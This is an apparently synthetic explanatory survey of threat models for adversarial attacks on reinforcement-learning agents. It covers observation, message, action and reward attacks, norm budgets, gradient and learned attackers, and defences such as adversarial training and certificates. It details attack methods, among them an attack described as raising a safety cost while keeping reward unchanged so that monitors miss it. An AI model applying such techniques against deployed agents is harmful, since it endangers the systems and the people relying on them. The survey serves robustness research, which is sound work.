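# Sparse message, l_p, observation and action attacks in reinforcement learning: what each threat model covers

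## What does a threat model for a reinforcement-learning agent specify?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. In most current systems, a neural network turns the agent's inputs into an action, and a slight, deliberately chosen change to a neural network's input can produce a very different output. An attacker who can tamper with a trained agent's sensors, the messages that other agents send it, or the commands it issues can make it act badly without changing the network itself.

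A threat model specifies what an attacker can alter, by how much and how often, what the attacker knows, and what the attack is meant to achieve. A claim that an agent is robust means little without one. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they target the state, the action, the reward or the model itself. Understanding these targets requires a formal description of the agent's task.

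### The decision process

The standard description of a reinforcement-learning task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) write it as a tuple (S, A, R, p, γ) in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. S is the set of the environment's possible states, and A is the set of the agent's possible actions. The transition probability p(s' | s, a) is the chance that the environment moves to state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action. R(s, a, s') is the reward for the move. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the total.

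A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted total of rewards, E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …], and learning is a search for a policy with a high value. Many attacks aim to lower this value.

An agent rarely has access to the whole state. A warehouse robot, for example, has a camera image and a wheel counter but not the position of every object in the building. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) as its general model. A POMDP adds a set of observations and a function O(x | s), the probability of observing x in state s, and the policy acts on observations instead of states. This can represent a faulty sensor, which errs with fixed probabilities, but not an attacker who picks the most damaging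 reading available. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a separate process, the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP).

With several agents, the model becomes a decentralised POMDP. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) uses a form with N agents that have their own actions and observations but share one reward function. At every step, each agent sends one message to every other agent, so each sends and receives N−1 messages. A message can be a single number or a vector, such as a pair of GPS coordinates. An agent's policy takes its own history and the messages it has received as input, so a drone in a team of ten chooses its next move from its own sensor record and nine messages.

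### One time step, and where an attacker can cut in

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides a time step into four moments when an attacker can intercept a value and replace it. The agent under attack is called the victim.

1. **State.** The environment enters a state. In a state attack the attacker changes it, for instance by shoving the robot half a metre to the left. The observation, the reward and the next state all follow from the altered state.
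2. **Observation.** The victim receives an observation. In an observation attack it receives a false one. The robot is still where it was, but it chooses its action from a wrong reading of its position.
3. **Action.** The victim chooses an action and the environment receives it. In an action attack the environment receives a different action, which then determines the reward and the next state. The victim may have chosen well, and the wheels turn the other way.
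4. **Reward.** The victim receives its reward. In a reward attack it receives a false number.

An attacker may target one of these surfaces or several at once. A reward attack affects only an agent that is still learning, because a fully trained policy chooses its actions from observations alone.

This scheme does not list messages separately because they reach the victim with its observation, at the second moment. Sun and colleagues accordingly describe communication as a subset of the policy's inputs. In practice, message attacks differ from other observation attacks in the access they require. An attacker can reach a victim whose own sensors are well protected by falsifying a message in transit or hacking the agent that sends it.

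In this literature, "state perturbation" can mean a change to what the agent observes rather than to the true state. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term for a small addition to the observation that enters the policy, which McMahan and colleagues would call an observation attack. The state-adversarial process of Zhang and colleagues also leaves the true state unchanged.

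### The admissible set

Some manipulations are physically impossible, and others would give the attacker away. McMahan and colleagues express both limits through an admissible set B of feasible manipulations. For an observation attack, B(s, o) contains the observations that the attacker may substitute when the state is s and the true observation is o. The sets for the other surfaces are B(s), B(s, o, a) and B(s, o, a, r). Each set may depend on everything that has happened so far in the step, since the same falsification can be feasible in one situation and not in another. If a set contains only the true value, as when B(s, o, a) = {a}, the attacker cannot use that surface. The same notation covers attacks on one surface or any combination, and McMahan and colleagues prove that the attacker's problem of choosing among these manipulations is itself a Markov decision process.

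Zhang and colleagues set the same kind of limit on observations, because an attacker without one can make the problem trivial. The attacker must choose each false observation from a set B(s), which usually contains states close to the true state s, such as the readings a sensor with a known error could give.

Threat models differ largely in the shape of this set. If the attacker may make only small changes, the set is a region around the true input, and a budget ε fixes its size. In the sparse message attack of Sun and colleagues, the set contains every list of N−1 messages that differs from the true list in at most C places, and the messages in those places can be changed by any amount. The attack requires C < (N−1)/2, so with ten drones (N = 10) the attacker controls at most four of the nine messages that reach the victim.

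### Size, number and timing

A budget can't be interpreted without its units. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) uses ε to limit the change to each coordinate of the observation in raw units, before any rescaling inside the victim, so each environment has its own budget. The same ε could be a tenth of a metre in one task and a tenth of a radian in another, and the two aren't directly comparable.

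A separate limit applies to the number of items the attacker can alter. These items may be messages, as with C, or whole agents. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) considers an attacker who perturbs only some members of a team to reduce the risk of detection.

The timing of an attack can matter as much as the size of its perturbations. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) introduced a "strategically-timed" attack, which perturbs the observation at only a small subset of time steps. In five Atari games, it reduced the reward as much as an attack at every step did, while striking a quarter as often. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) includes timing in the threat model as a function that gives each state a probability of attack. Sun and colleagues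 let the attacker strike at every step. If the other limits are the same, a guarantee against that attacker also covers one who strikes rarely, but the reverse does not hold.

### What the attacker knows

The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

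In reinforcement learning, "black-box" covers a wide range of attacker access. The black-box attacker in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* cannot inspect the victim's policy but can interact with the unattacked environment, and builds a substitute policy to attack in place of the real one. This works because a perturbation that fools one policy often fools another trained for the same task. The attacker in the demonstration-guided work has only recordings of the task performed safely, possibly by another policy, and sends the victim no trial inputs.

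Andam and colleagues study attackers with even less access. One can read and perturb the observations of a team of agents but has no access to their actions, rewards, policies or training environment. This attacker trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then looks for small perturbations that make these predictions as wrong as possible, so that the agents no longer have a consistent picture of their surroundings and fail to coordinate. Another attacker cannot even read the observations. It knows only the number of agents and the size and range of their observations, and it pushes the agents' observations in mutually perpendicular directions. In tests on 22 tasks, effective attacks remained possible under these restrictions, and in several tasks the attacker that reads observations did as well as or better than one that had learned to imitate the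 victim.

Andam and colleagues regard full knowledge of a deployed policy as impractical. NIST concedes that white-box assumptions are very strong but defends them as a test against the worst case. Both are right, because black-box and white-box tests serve different purposes. A successful black-box attack is good evidence of danger because it requires so little of the attacker. White-box tests are better for assessing safety, since the failure of a black-box attack is poor evidence that an agent is safe.

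### What the attacker wants

McMahan and colleagues give the attacker its own reward function, g. If the attacker wants to hurt the victim, g = −r, where r is the victim's reward. If it wants the victim to follow a chosen policy, g is 1 when the victim's action matches that policy and 0 otherwise. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes an "enchanting" attack that steered agents to a state the attacker had chosen, with a success rate above 70%. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attacker that tries to raise a separate safety cost while keeping the ordinary reward nearly unchanged, so that nobody monitoring the reward notices.

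These aims are easy to confuse with the simpler aim of changing the victim's action. Standen and colleagues separate the success of an attack (the victim acts differently) from its impact (the system performs worse). A well-trained agent often has several good ways to reach its goal, and an attack that switches it from one to another succeeds without doing harm. Attack success rate, a metric borrowed from image classification, can therefore overstate the damage.

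### Attacks during training and after it

A threat model also specifies when the attacker intervenes. NIST uses "poisoning" only for attacks during training and calls altering a deployed model's inputs "evasion". In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker alters actions and rewards during training to make the agents learn a policy the attacker has chosen, and incurs a penalty that grows with the total manipulation. In some games, the attacker cannot do this efficiently by altering only actions or only rewards, even with full knowledge.

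In a test-time attack, the policy has stopped learning, so the attacker cannot change its parameters but can rely on them staying fixed. The threat models for small perturbations, sparse messages and action takeovers all describe test-time attacks. Adversarial training, in which a developer lets a simulated attacker perturb the agent while it learns, is a defence against these attacks, not a form of poisoning.

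### Measuring a change

Calling a change small requires a measure of size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the measures commonly used for images, which researchers have also applied to reinforcement learning. If the change is the vector v = (v_1, …, v_n), the altered input minus the true one, then its l_p norm for p ≥ 1 is (|v_1|^p + … + |v_n|^p)^(1/p). The l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the l_2 norm is Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest absolute change dominates, and the l_infinity norm is equal to it. The l_0 "norm" counts the nonzero entries. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change leaves the count the same.

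The change v = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 1.2) has three nonzero entries, so its l_0 value is 3. Its l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 1.9. Its l_2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squares, √(0.09 + 0.16 + 1.44) = √1.69 = 1.3. Its l_infinity norm is the largest absolute value, 1.2. The table compares this change with one spread evenly over all four coordinates.

| Change | l_0 | l_1 | l_2 | l_infinity |
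|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.4, 0, 1.2) | 3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The even change is larger than the other by l_0 and l_1 but smaller by l_2 and l_infinity. The norms disagree much more on large inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, turning one greyscale pixel from black to white has an l_2 norm of 1, and so does shifting each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01. The l_infinity norm is 1 for the single pixel and 0.01 for the shift, while l_0 is 1 for the single pixel and 10,000 for the shift.

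A threat model also has to define what counts as one item. A colour pixel consists of three numbers, and Carlini and Wagner count one change whether one, two or all three differ. Sun and colleagues likewise count each message as one item, and an attacker who controls a message of twenty numbers may rewrite all twenty.

### Channel and measure

"Observation attack", "message attack" and "action attack" name the channel an attacker uses. "l_p attack" refers to how the change is measured, and "sparse" to a limit on the number of items changed. A threat model needs a choice about each of these, and the choices are independent. Standen and colleagues study false messages to a single victim, as do Sun and colleagues. Both groups limit the number of altered messages, but Standen and colleagues also limit each message's l_2 distance from the original. Andam and colleagues limit changes to observations,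 using the l_infinity norm.

One attack can fit several of the four usual labels (sparse message, l_p, observation and action). Suppose an attacker shifts every number in two of a drone's nine incoming messages by at most 0.01. This is an l_infinity attack with ε = 0.01, and it also fits the sparse message model if C, the number of messages the attacker may corrupt, is at least 2. Because messages are input to the policy, the attack changes what the drone perceives without changing the true state, as an observation attack does.

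## What can an attacker do with small changes to the observation?

Much research on attacks against trained agents concerns small errors added to every number in the observation. For example, a car that plans its route from GPS readings can hit a wall if the reported position is slightly wrong. Zhang and colleagues used this example in 2020 to introduce the SA-MDP, the standard model of such attacks.

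### The state-adversarial decision process

In an SA-MDP, the attacker is a function ν that replaces each true state s with a false one, ν(s), from the admissible set B(s). A single step has four parts:

1. The environment is in state s.
2. The attacker shows the agent ν(s).
3. The agent draws an action a from π(· | ν(s)), as it would if the false state were true.
4. The environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and pays the reward R(s, a, s′). Both depend on the true state.

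In experiments, B(s) is usually an l_infinity ball, which contains every reading that differs from the true one by at most ε in each coordinate. The attacker can use the full ε at every step.

For a fixed policy and a fixed attacker, the value of a state is

V(s) = Σ_a π(a | ν(s)) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

This is the usual equation for the value of a policy, with ν(s) in place of s where the agent chooses its action. The strongest attacker picks the false state that makes the right-hand side as small as possible:

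V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying this equation converges to the policy's value under the strongest attack. The worst case for a given policy is therefore well defined, and it can be computed in a small environment.

The defender's problem is harder, because a best policy may not exist. Zhang and colleagues show this with an environment of three states and two actions, in which the attacker may report any state as any other and γ is 0.99. Only action 2 earns a reward in state 1, and only action 1 earns one in states 2 and 3. An agent that sees the true state can earn 1 per step, for a discounted total of 100. Under attack the same policy earns nothing, because the attacker always reports a state that leads the agent to choose the wrong action. An agent that chooses between the two actions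 with equal probability earns 50 from every state, attacked or not, because its behaviour does not depend on what it sees.

A policy that always takes action 1 has a value of 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1, which the agent then never leaves. Any policy with a value of 100 from states 2 and 3 must take action 1 whatever it observes, so its value from state 1 is also 0. The coin-tossing agent gets 50 from state 1, so no policy is best from every state.

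This result applies to stationary policies that depend only on the current observation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows in a small grid world that memory can help. An attacker that could shift the agent's reported position by one cell repeatedly drove an otherwise optimal agent into a trap. The agent chose its actions from a table, without a neural network, so the fault lay in the policy itself and not in a network's sensitivity to its inputs. Against a fixed attacker, the task becomes partially observable, and a controller with eight memory states earned close to the full reward.

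The 2020 paper also bounds the loss of value under the strongest attack. The loss is at most K times the largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), where ŝ ranges over B(s). Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The constant K is 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest absolute reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, K is about 19,800, while no policy can be worth more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the attack shifts the agent's action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. It has mainly been used to justify training policies that respond smoothly to their inputs.

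### Attacks on a single decision

The simplest attack uses the gradient of the victim's network, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each input on the output. The attacker takes the action a* that the victim prefers and computes the false observation

ŝ = s − ε · sign(∇_s π(a* | s)).

Every coordinate moves by the full ε in the direction that makes a* less likely. On a high-dimensional input, these changes add up. If each of 10,000 pixels has a gradient of 0.1, changing each by 0.001 shifts the output by about 1. Huang and colleagues applied this method to reinforcement learning in 2017. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls it MinBest. A stronger version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several smaller steps and clips the result to the ε-ball after each one.

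Changing the victim's action does not always harm the victim, so other attacks use a critic, a function Q(s, a) that estimates the future reward of taking action a in state s. They look for the false state ŝ that leads the victim to the action with the lowest Q. An earlier version of this attack mistakenly evaluated Q at the false state. Zhang and colleagues (2020) corrected it to use the true state, because an action's consequences depend on the true state.

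The strength of this attack depends on the quality of its critic. In Zhang and colleagues' Robust Sarsa attack, the attacker trains a new critic by watching the victim, with a penalty that keeps the critic's estimates from changing sharply when the action changes slightly. Their maximal action difference (MAD) attack needs no critic. It searches for the false observation that changes the victim's action distribution the most. The gradient of this difference is zero at the true observation, so the search adds random noise to move away from that point.

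### Attacks that plan ahead

All these attacks treat each step separately. An attacker who plans ahead might accept an action that does no immediate harm because it leads the victim towards a state where it will do badly. Sun and colleagues prove that single-step methods can therefore miss the strongest attack.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) find long-term attacks with reinforcement learning. If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim and its environment as one decision process, in which the attacker's action is a perturbation and its reward is the negative of the victim's. The attacker's network takes the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the algorithm clips to the ε-ball. The victim acts on the perturbed observation, and an ordinary learning algorithm updates the attacker's network. The attacker needs to run the victim many times but doesn't need its gradients.

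The difficulty is the size of the attacker's action space. In a video game, the attacker has to choose a whole image of perturbations at each step. Sun and colleagues split the task between a learned "director" and an "actor" that does no learning:

1. The director reads the state and picks a harmful target. For a victim that always takes its top-scoring action, the target is one of the game's actions, of which there are at most 18 in Atari.
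2. The actor uses the victim's gradients to find a perturbation within ε that raises the target action's score as far as possible above every other action's.
3. The victim acts, and the director learns from the negative of the victim's reward.

If the victim samples its actions from a distribution, the director instead picks a direction in which to push the action probabilities, and the actor pushes them as far that way as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director produces the strongest possible attack if the actor solves its part exactly, but in practice the actor's solution is approximate. The method also needs access to the victim's network, unlike the 2021 attack by Zhang and colleagues.

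The table gives the average episode rewards that Sun and colleagues reported for undefended agents in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which simple robots learn to move forward. The agents were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. At every step, the attacker can change each coordinate of the observation by up to ε, measured after the observations are rescaled to a common range.

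| Task | Input numbers | ε | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3167 | 2101 | 1410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4472 | 3007 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7117 | 5486 | 1836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5687 | 5261 | 1759 | 268 | −872 | −2580 |

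Robust Sarsa makes the Ant robot more or less stand still, while the planning attackers make it walk backwards. The director-and-actor method has its largest advantage on Ant, which has the most inputs. It does worse than the simpler learned attacker on HalfCheetah.

The gap is wider on Atari games. A deep Q-network (DQN), which scores each action and takes the best, won Pong by the maximum 21 points. With ε = 0.0002 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, MinBest lowered its score to −10 and the director-and-actor attack lowered it to −21, the worst possible. The learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues left it at 20, because it had not found a good attack in the same number of training steps. In RoadRunner, ε = 0.0005 reduced a score of about 46,000 to zero. These budgets are well below one grey level of an ordinary 8-bit image, which is 1/255 or about 0.004. An attacker in front of the camera could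 not reliably make such fine changes, which require access to the numbers that enter the network.

The black-box attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* computes gradients through its own models. It uses 20 recorded episodes of safe driving or flying, and practice in a similar environment, to train a substitute for the victim's policy, a predictor of the next observation, and a score for how much that observation differs from the safe recordings. It then looks for the perturbation that would lead the substitute to the next observation least like the safe recordings, and applies the same perturbation to the real victim's observation. The attack caused more safety violations than every other attack with equal access in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. In 7 of those 12, it also did better than attacks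 that could use the victim's own critics.

### Defences

One family of defences adds a smoothness penalty to the training objective. For each state visited in training, an inner search finds the reading in B(s) that most changes the agent's action distribution, and the penalty grows with that change. Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave versions for three common learning algorithms. For DQN, which chooses from a short list of actions, the penalty applies when some reading in B(s) would make another action score higher than the original choice, or nearly as high.

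A strong penalty makes the agent sluggish. On Hopper, raising the penalty's weight to 1.0 cut the reward without an attack from 3705 with the standard setting to 1436. None of the weights made the agent as robust as the best agents trained against a learned attacker.

Lipschitz methods pursue the same goal by limiting how quickly the network's output can change. A function f is L-Lipschitz if ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. An attack of size ε can then change each action's score by at most Lε, so the preferred action keeps the highest score if it leads by more than 2Lε. With L = 5 and ε = 0.01, a lead greater than 0.1 is safe. Building the limit into the network guarantees this, whereas penalising steep changes during training only encourages it. Russo and Proutiere proposed such a penalty in 2019 but, as Zhang and colleagues note, applied it only to DQN. However, a small L also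 prevents the network from reacting sharply where the task requires it, for instance when a one-pixel movement of a ball changes which way the agent should move.

Early adversarial training used weak critic-based attacks and worked badly. In 2020, a Hopper agent that Zhang and colleagues had trained with half its steps under attack earned a reward of only 174 even when it was not attacked. A version they tested in 2021 earned 2755 without an attack but only 291 under the strongest attack, less than the 636 earned by an undefended agent.

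They replaced it with alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), in which the attacker trains against a fixed agent, then the agent trains against the fixed attacker, and the cycle repeats. With a memory network for the agent and a smoothness penalty, ATLA kept the Ant agent's score at 3765 under the strongest attack then available. Within months, the director-and-actor attack reduced the same agent's score to 220. Agents that Sun and colleagues trained against their own attacker kept a score of 2986. A score under attack is an upper limit on the agent's worst-case score, and better attacks have repeatedly lowered that limit.

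Attack strength during training is another problem. If the attacks are too strong, the agent never completes the task and has nothing to learn from, and if they are too weak, it learns no robustness. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that hides most of the observation, which does little harm in open country but makes a narrow bridge impossible to cross. Their method adapts the attack's size to each state, so that a fraction α of the gap between the worst-case reward and the normal reward remains achievable. If a state is worth 100 normally and 20 under the worst attack, α = 0.3 means that the agent's best response must still be able to earn 44. A learned critic estimates the largest attack that meets this condition. For intermediate α, Schott and colleagues report that the method gives robustness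 over a wider range of attack sizes than training with one fixed size or randomly drawn sizes, and that it loses little ordinary performance.

### Results since 2025

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) removes the separate attacker from alternating training. The attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's, so the agent's value estimates, with the sign reversed, also serve as the attacker's. The method is called virtual alternative training (VALT). In one version, VALT-SOFT, the simulated attacker picks a false observation ŝ with probability proportional to exp(−V(s, ŝ)/α), instead of searching for the single worst one. Here V(s, ŝ) is the agent's expected future reward if it sees ŝ in state s, and a small α concentrates the attack on the worst observations. Another version, VALT-EPS, mixes the worst observation it can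 find with uniform noise.

Both build on soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and so needs fewer steps than PPO. On HalfCheetah, VALT trained for 1 million steps and ATLA for 10 million.

Each cell in the next table gives the average reward without an attack, then under the most damaging of up to nine attacks, including the planning attacks. The budgets are unchanged. The last column shows whichever PPO-based defence had the highest worst-case score. One of these defences, WocaR, estimates the worst-case value of each action during training without also training an attacker.

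| Task | SAC, no defence | SAC with smoothness penalty | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT | Best PPO-based defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10985 / −51 | 6350 / 2026 | 6027 / 4647 | 5881 / 3584 | 5082 / 3504 (ATLA with penalty) |
| Hopper | 3199 / 2979 | 3237 / 2947 | 3297 / 3212 | 3228 / 2986 | 3484 / 1806 (ATLA with penalty) |
| Walker2d | 5866 / 337 | 5840 / 5180 | 5901 / 3442 | 5604 / 4981 | 4579 / 3791 (WocaR) |
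| Ant | 6583 / −1953 | 6790 / 68 | 6332 / 1487 | 6719 / 2757 | 5543 / 3196 (penalty only) |

The results support a narrower claim than Nakanishi and colleagues make when they describe VALT as exceptionally robust on all four tasks. VALT-EPS is clearly best on HalfCheetah, although it gives up nearly half of the reward that an undefended agent earns there without an attack. On Walker2d and Ant, an agent with only the smoothness penalty of 2020 has the best worst-case score. On Hopper, the choice of learning algorithm matters more than the defence, since undefended SAC keeps 2979 and every PPO-based defence falls below 1900. Many of the scores under attack also vary widely between episodes. For example, the lowest score for VALT-EPS on Ant is 1487, with a standard deviation of 1176.

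Several of VALT's lowest scores come from PGD attacks on the agent's own critic. An accurate critic helps the agent learn, but it also gives a white-box attacker a good estimate of which mistake would reduce the agent's return the most.

The 2026 work on demonstration-guided attacks also tested the smoothness penalty, in a comparison of six hardened versions of its victims. The penalty reduced the safety violations that the attack caused, while the adversarial training schemes protected the victims inconsistently.

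### Guarantees for single actions

A certificate replaces the search for attacks with a proof. The most direct method computes bounds on the network's output over the whole of B(s). Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, the true inputs are 1 and 0.5, and ε is 0.1. The neuron's output is 0.5 without an attack and between 0 and 1 under any attack within ε. Passing such intervals from layer to layer gives a range for each action's score. If the preferred action's lowest possible score is above every other action's highest, no attack within ε can change the choice. The ranges grow looser with each layer because the calculation allows every neuron to reach its extreme at once. Convex relaxations tighten the ranges by enclosing the network's behaviour in a closer-fitting shape that is still tractable.

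Zhang and colleagues (2020) certified DQN agents in this way at ε = 1/255 per pixel at each step. For agents trained with a smoothness penalty using convex relaxation, the share of actions that no such attack could change was 100% in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. If every step of an episode is certified, the attack cannot alter the episode. A single uncertified step removes this guarantee, because one changed action may change the rest of the episode. The RoadRunner agent lost no reward under the attacks tested, but the certificate does not guarantee it a minimum score.

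A network can resist known attacks and still be hard to certify. A Pong agent trained with a gradient search instead of the relaxation also kept its perfect score under attack, but the method could not certify any of its actions.

An agent can also use output bounds to choose actions while it runs. CARRL (Lütjens et al., 2020) computes a lower bound on each action's value over an ε-ball around the current observation and takes the action with the highest bound. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes this and several later certificates.

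### Guarantees for whole episodes

Most methods that guarantee a total reward use randomised smoothing, in which the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before passing it to the policy. An attack shifts the centre of the resulting distribution of noisy observations. If the shift is small compared with σ, the original and shifted distributions overlap heavily. The policy then receives nearly the same mix of inputs, so its behaviour cannot change much, however irregular the network is.

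Wu and colleagues applied this idea in CROP (Certifying Robust Policies for Reinforcement Learning, 2022), which limits the change to each observation separately. CROP averages the critic's scores over the noise, which makes them Lipschitz. It then uses the gap between the top two actions' scores to calculate how far an observation can change without changing the chosen action. CROP also has two methods for bounding total reward. One runs many noisy episodes and derives a statistical lower bound. The other gives tighter bounds by enumerating the actions an attacker could force at each step and following the resulting episodes.

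Kumar and colleagues (2021) limit the attacker's changes over the whole episode, requiring √(‖δ_1‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²) ≤ ε, where δ_t is the change to the observation at step t and the norms are l_2. The attacker may divide this budget among the steps in any way and adapt to what has happened so far. According to Li and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues prove that it is enough to consider an attacker who puts the whole change into one coordinate of the first observation. The problem then reduces to shifting a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ by ε. If the agent reaches a given total reward with probability q without an attack, it does so with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ) under attack, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For q = 0.9, the guarantee is 0.78 when ε is half of σ and 0.24 when ε is twice σ. More noise gives a better guarantee but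 makes the agent worse at its task.

Li and colleagues extend this line of work to agents that should avoid risk. They replace the expected total reward X with (1/β) log E[exp(βX)], where β is negative. For small β this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so variability lowers the value. With β = −0.2, an even chance of 10 or nothing is worth about 2.8, against 5 for an agent indifferent to risk. The budget again covers the whole episode and can use any l_p norm with finite p, which excludes the l_infinity budget used in most attack experiments.

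Their certificate replaces the possible attacks with a larger set that is easier to search, namely all distributions over episodes that are close enough to the unattacked one. The result is a convex problem in two variables that can be solved approximately using sampled episodes, giving a bound that holds with 99% confidence. To set the allowed distance, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker changes only the initial observation, reasoning that this change affects everything that follows. The result of Kumar and colleagues supports this step for an l_2 budget, but for larger p it remains an assumption.

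In tests on Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-replacement problem, training for risk aversion generally raised the certified bounds, especially at larger budgets. Too much risk aversion made the agents overcautious and lowered the bounds again. The budgets ranged up to 1, while the noise in Lunar Lander had σ = 0.05. With that noise, the total variation distance between the original and shifted distributions can already reach 0.95 at ε = 0.2, so the guarantees for most of these budgets must be weak.

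Per-step and whole-episode budgets are hard to compare because the same ε allows very different changes under each. An attacker who can change d coordinates by ε at each of T steps can produce a total l_2 change of up to ε√(dT). For Hopper, with 11 inputs, ε = 0.075 and an episode of 1,000 steps, this is about 7.9. A whole-episode certificate would need a budget of that size to cover the attacks in the tables above. Smoothing noise on that scale would be far larger than the normal variation in the observations, which is typically about 1 per normalised coordinate. Conversely, an attacker with a small whole-episode budget can use all of it on one critical step, which a per-step certificate with a smaller ε does not cover.

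### Noise and small tampering

The model suits a sensor with a known maximum error. If a position reading is never more than 5 centimetres off, every possible reading lies in B(s), whatever the distribution of the errors and however errors at different times are related, so a certificate for B(s) needs no statistical model of the sensor. The model fits Gaussian noise less well, because such noise will sometimes exceed any ε.

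The worst case often greatly overstates the harm from ordinary noise. Random errors of up to 0.15 per coordinate reduced the undefended Ant agent's reward by about 7%, while the strongest attack of the same size sent it backwards. On Hopper, though, random errors alone reduced the reward by a third. An engineer worried only about noise can test the agent with noise and may not want to give up ordinary performance for worst-case robustness.

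The worst case is the right standard for an intruder who can add small offsets to a sensor's data but must keep each one below a plausibility check's threshold. An l_infinity ball describes this attacker closely because the check limits each number separately and the intruder can change all of them at once. A sticker on a road sign lies outside the ball because it may change a few pixels completely.

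## Which observation attacks does a norm bound leave out?

An l_infinity budget does not suit an attacker who covers part of a camera's view, replaces the picture with a convincing one of another situation, or cares mainly about staying unnoticed. The SA-MDP still describes all three, because they do not change the true state and the admissible set B(s) can have any shape. However, many attacks and proofs built on the SA-MDP assume that B(s) is a small ball around the true observation.

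### A few pixels changed completely

In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) looked for the smallest number of pixels that would defeat agents playing six Atari games. The agents, trained with DQN and three other algorithms, saw greyscale images of 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels. The attacker could submit images and read the action probabilities but could not access the network's gradients. On each attacked frame, it could change up to n pixels to any grey value, which makes this an l_0 attack with budget n.

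The attacker searches with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of ten candidate changes, recombines and mutates them, and repeats. If o is the action the agent would take on the true frame, a candidate image ŝ scores

D = max over j ≠ o of π(j | ŝ) − π(o | ŝ).

The search stops when D is positive, which means that another action now ranks first, or after 400 evaluations. Pixels that worked on one frame sometimes worked on the next without any search, so an attacker may need far fewer queries than this limit allows.

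In Breakout, changing one pixel per attacked frame cut the reward of all four agents by more than half. In Qbert, changing two pixels reduced the DQN agent's reward from about 10,000 to zero. Changing four pixels defeated most agents almost completely. These attacks changed only the frames on which the agent was more confident than average. With a stricter rule for choosing frames, changing one pixel on about 6 of 535 frames reduced the DQN agent's Breakout reward from 224 to 13.7. Attacking a few frames can do this much damage because the player loses one of five lives with each missed ball.

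The Atari certificates of Zhang and colleagues do not cover an attack that turns one pixel from black to white, because that change is 255 times the certified budget.

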